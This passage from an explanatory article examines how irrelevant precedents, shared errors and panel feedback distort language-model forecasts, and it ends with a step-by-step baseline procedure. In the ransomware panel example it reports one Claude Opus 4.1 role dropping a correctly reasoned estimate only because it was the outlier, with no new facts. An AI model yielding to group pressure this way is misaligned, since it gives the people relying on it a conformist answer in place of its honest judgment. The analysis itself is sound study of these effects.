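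Other ways of making models firmer also weaken their response to evidence. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) compares three methods on medical questions, using a score that rewards both accepting valid corrections and resisting pressure that comes without evidence. The method with the best score, 90%, accepted only 60% of the valid corrections, while the method with the worst score, 36%, accepted 98% of them.

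### Averaging runs that share a precedent

Averaging several runs leaves the model's response to good evidence intact, and it reliably reduces random variation. It does nothing about an error that every run shares. If the shared error is the same size in each run and the rest is independent noise, then:

expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (standard deviation of single runs)² ÷ number of runs

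Suppose the true probability of a withdrawal is 12%, mentioning Apollo 13 raises the forecast in every run by 7 points, and single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected squared error is 0.0074 for one run, 0.0052 for ten and 0.0049 for a hundred. More runs can't bring it below 0.0049, the square of the 7-point bias they share. The hundred runs would give a steady average of about 19%, and a user could easily mistake that steadiness for accuracy. Asking one run for several weighted estimates is even less useful, since they all come from the same conversation.

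Combining forecasts from different models helps if their errors differ. Douven trained two programs to combine 15 models' forecasts, using 160 older questions, and tested them on 94 newer ones. Both programs had better Brier scores than any individual model and than simple averages. The simpler program, which gives each model a fixed weight, did about as well as the other, a neural network. But those weights come from questions without added precedents, so they can't correct for a precedent that appears in all 15 models' prompts. Some shifts might cancel out if the models respond in opposite directions, as Claude and Grok did to the history of disasters, but forecasters can't rely on this.

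Leaving the precedent out of half the runs would only halve the shift, giving an average forecast of about 15.5%. Comparing the two halves is more useful than averaging them, because the comparison shows that the precedent has an effect and that the forecaster should remove it from every run.

### A panel that sees its own numbers

Runs that start out independent can also become dependent. In the Delphi method, which organisations have used since the 1950s to estimate risks, experts give separate estimates, see an anonymous summary and can then revise. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with language models playing different roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer.

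The models' estimates responded well to relevant information. When a panel estimated how often AI agents succeed at computer security tasks, prompts without the names of the agents and the test produced estimates that had a correlation of −0.22 with the true rates. With the names and descriptions, the correlation was 0.97. In a study of sea-level rise, adding newer measurements lowered GPT-5.1's middle estimates by 11% to 28%.

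In a study of ransomware, showing the panel a summary of its own estimates brought the estimates from different roles played by the same model closer together. They differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the roles read the summary. The gap between different models playing the same role barely changed, from 4.8 points to 4.4. A user who saw only the final round might have concluded that the roles had independently reached the same answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the first-round spread and the differences between models as better signs of uncertainty.

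This can spread an error, as one ransomware question shows. The panel had to estimate the average ransom. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. The wording was unclear about whether the average should include victims who paid nothing. The human experts used the $550,000. In a panel of five Claude Opus 4.1 roles, four started from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000, and one started from the full amount.

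The panel then received a summary listing the lowest estimate as $170,000, the mean as $254,000 and the highest as $575,000, with a note that one expert was notably higher than the rest. The role with the highest estimate had read the question the same way as the human experts. It lowered its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and should moderate, though it had received no new facts about ransoms. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the corresponding role kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

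Averaging would not have corrected the Opus panel's forecast, because four of its five members made the same mistake. The first-round median was $175,000, so the one better estimate had almost no effect on it. Lorenz and Fritz solved the problem by stating that they wanted the average among victims who paid. With that wording, every first-round estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000.

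None of this involved an unrelated precedent, and other panel members' estimates can be real evidence. But if one panel member mentioned Apollo 13 and the summary repeated it, the story would enter the prompts of members who hadn't seen it. Forecasters can prevent this by saving the first-round estimates before anyone sees a summary, and by asking panel members to give a new fact or a corrected reading when they revise.

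### Recording the baseline first

The remedies work best together if the forecaster writes down the reference class and the baseline forecast before looking at any precedent. Otherwise it is tempting to choose a reference class that fits the story. For Apollo, the steps could be:

1. Write down the exact question, the deadline and what counts as a withdrawal.
2. Choose the reference class and count the outcomes. Here, 3 of 20 similar companies withdrew, so the base rate is 15%. If another class is also reasonable, such as the five companies that Apollo's bank advised, record its base rate too.
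3. Give the question, the base rate and current facts about the company to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen any precedent. Run it 20 times and record the average and the spread. Suppose the average is 12%.
4. Describe each precedent in one plain sentence, and check that the reference class doesn't already include it. In separate conversations, ask how often one would see such a case before a withdrawal, and how often before a successful listing.
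5. Calculate the new forecast outside the model. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the competitor raises 12% to 21%. Apollo 13 has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing.
6. Ask the model for a direct forecast with the precedents in the prompt, and compare. If it gives 30%, look for a fact that would justify the difference. If there isn't one, keep 21%.
7. Save all these numbers and score them once the outcome is known.

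Asking older models for a base rate improved their forecasts only slightly, if at all, so the count in the second step should come from real records wherever possible. A wide spread in the third step is a rough warning sign, since less certain models moved further towards irrelevant numbers. Questions with a wide spread should get the full three-prompt test.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the model has to read the precedent to judge it. A plain sentence such as "a space mission turned back in 1970" is less dramatic, but the model might still return a likelihood ratio of 1.3. A person can easily overrule that for Apollo 13, but less easily for a bank failure in another country. The method can also be too cautious, for example if the competitor withdrew for a reason that applies even more strongly to Apollo. After a few hundred resolved questions, the forecaster can use the saved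 numbers to check whether the calculated forecasts score better than the direct ones. If they don't, the forecaster should revise the likelihood ratios or go back to the direct forecasts.
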